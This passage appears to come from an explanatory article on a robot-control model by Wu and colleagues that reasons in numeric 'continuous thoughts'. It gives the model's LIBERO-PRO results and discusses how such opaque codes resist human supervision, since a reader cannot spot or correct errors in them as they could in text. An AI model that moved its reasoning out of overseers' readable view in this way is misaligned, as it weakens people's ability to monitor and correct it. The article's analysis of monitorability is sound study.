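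Their model reasons in lists of numbers, which they call continuous thoughts. It produces up to two thoughts, compresses each into a code of 128 numbers, and uses the codes to generate the next 16 movements. To encourage useful thoughts, a second version of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first's, must also predict the expert's movements during training using the same codes.

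Wu and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark that changes the appearance and position of objects, the wording of instructions and the task itself. Its average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, the model they built on. The largest gains came when the objects' positions changed (from 26.8% to 39.3%) or the task changed (from 24.8% to 37.1%). The model also outperformed π0.5 on average on two physical robots. These comparisons don't include a version of the same model that reasons in text, so they don't show that continuous thoughts work better than words.

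Continuous thoughts don't remove the bypass either. Both versions of the model still receive the image and the instruction when they predict movements, so the second version could succeed without relying much on the codes. Success fell when the researchers trained a model without explicit thoughts, but as with text, a benefit from training with thoughts doesn't prove that the finished policy follows them.

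In one test, someone threw a pair of green socks from the left side of the robot's workspace to the right partway through an attempt. The codes shifted toward the pattern typical of socks on the right, which suggests that they tracked the target. Researchers could test the codes' influence by swapping them between attempts. For a supervisor, however, the codes are much less useful than words. A person who reads "pick up the yellow socks" can see the mistake and correct the color, but has no obvious way to find or correct the same mistake in a list of 128 numbers.
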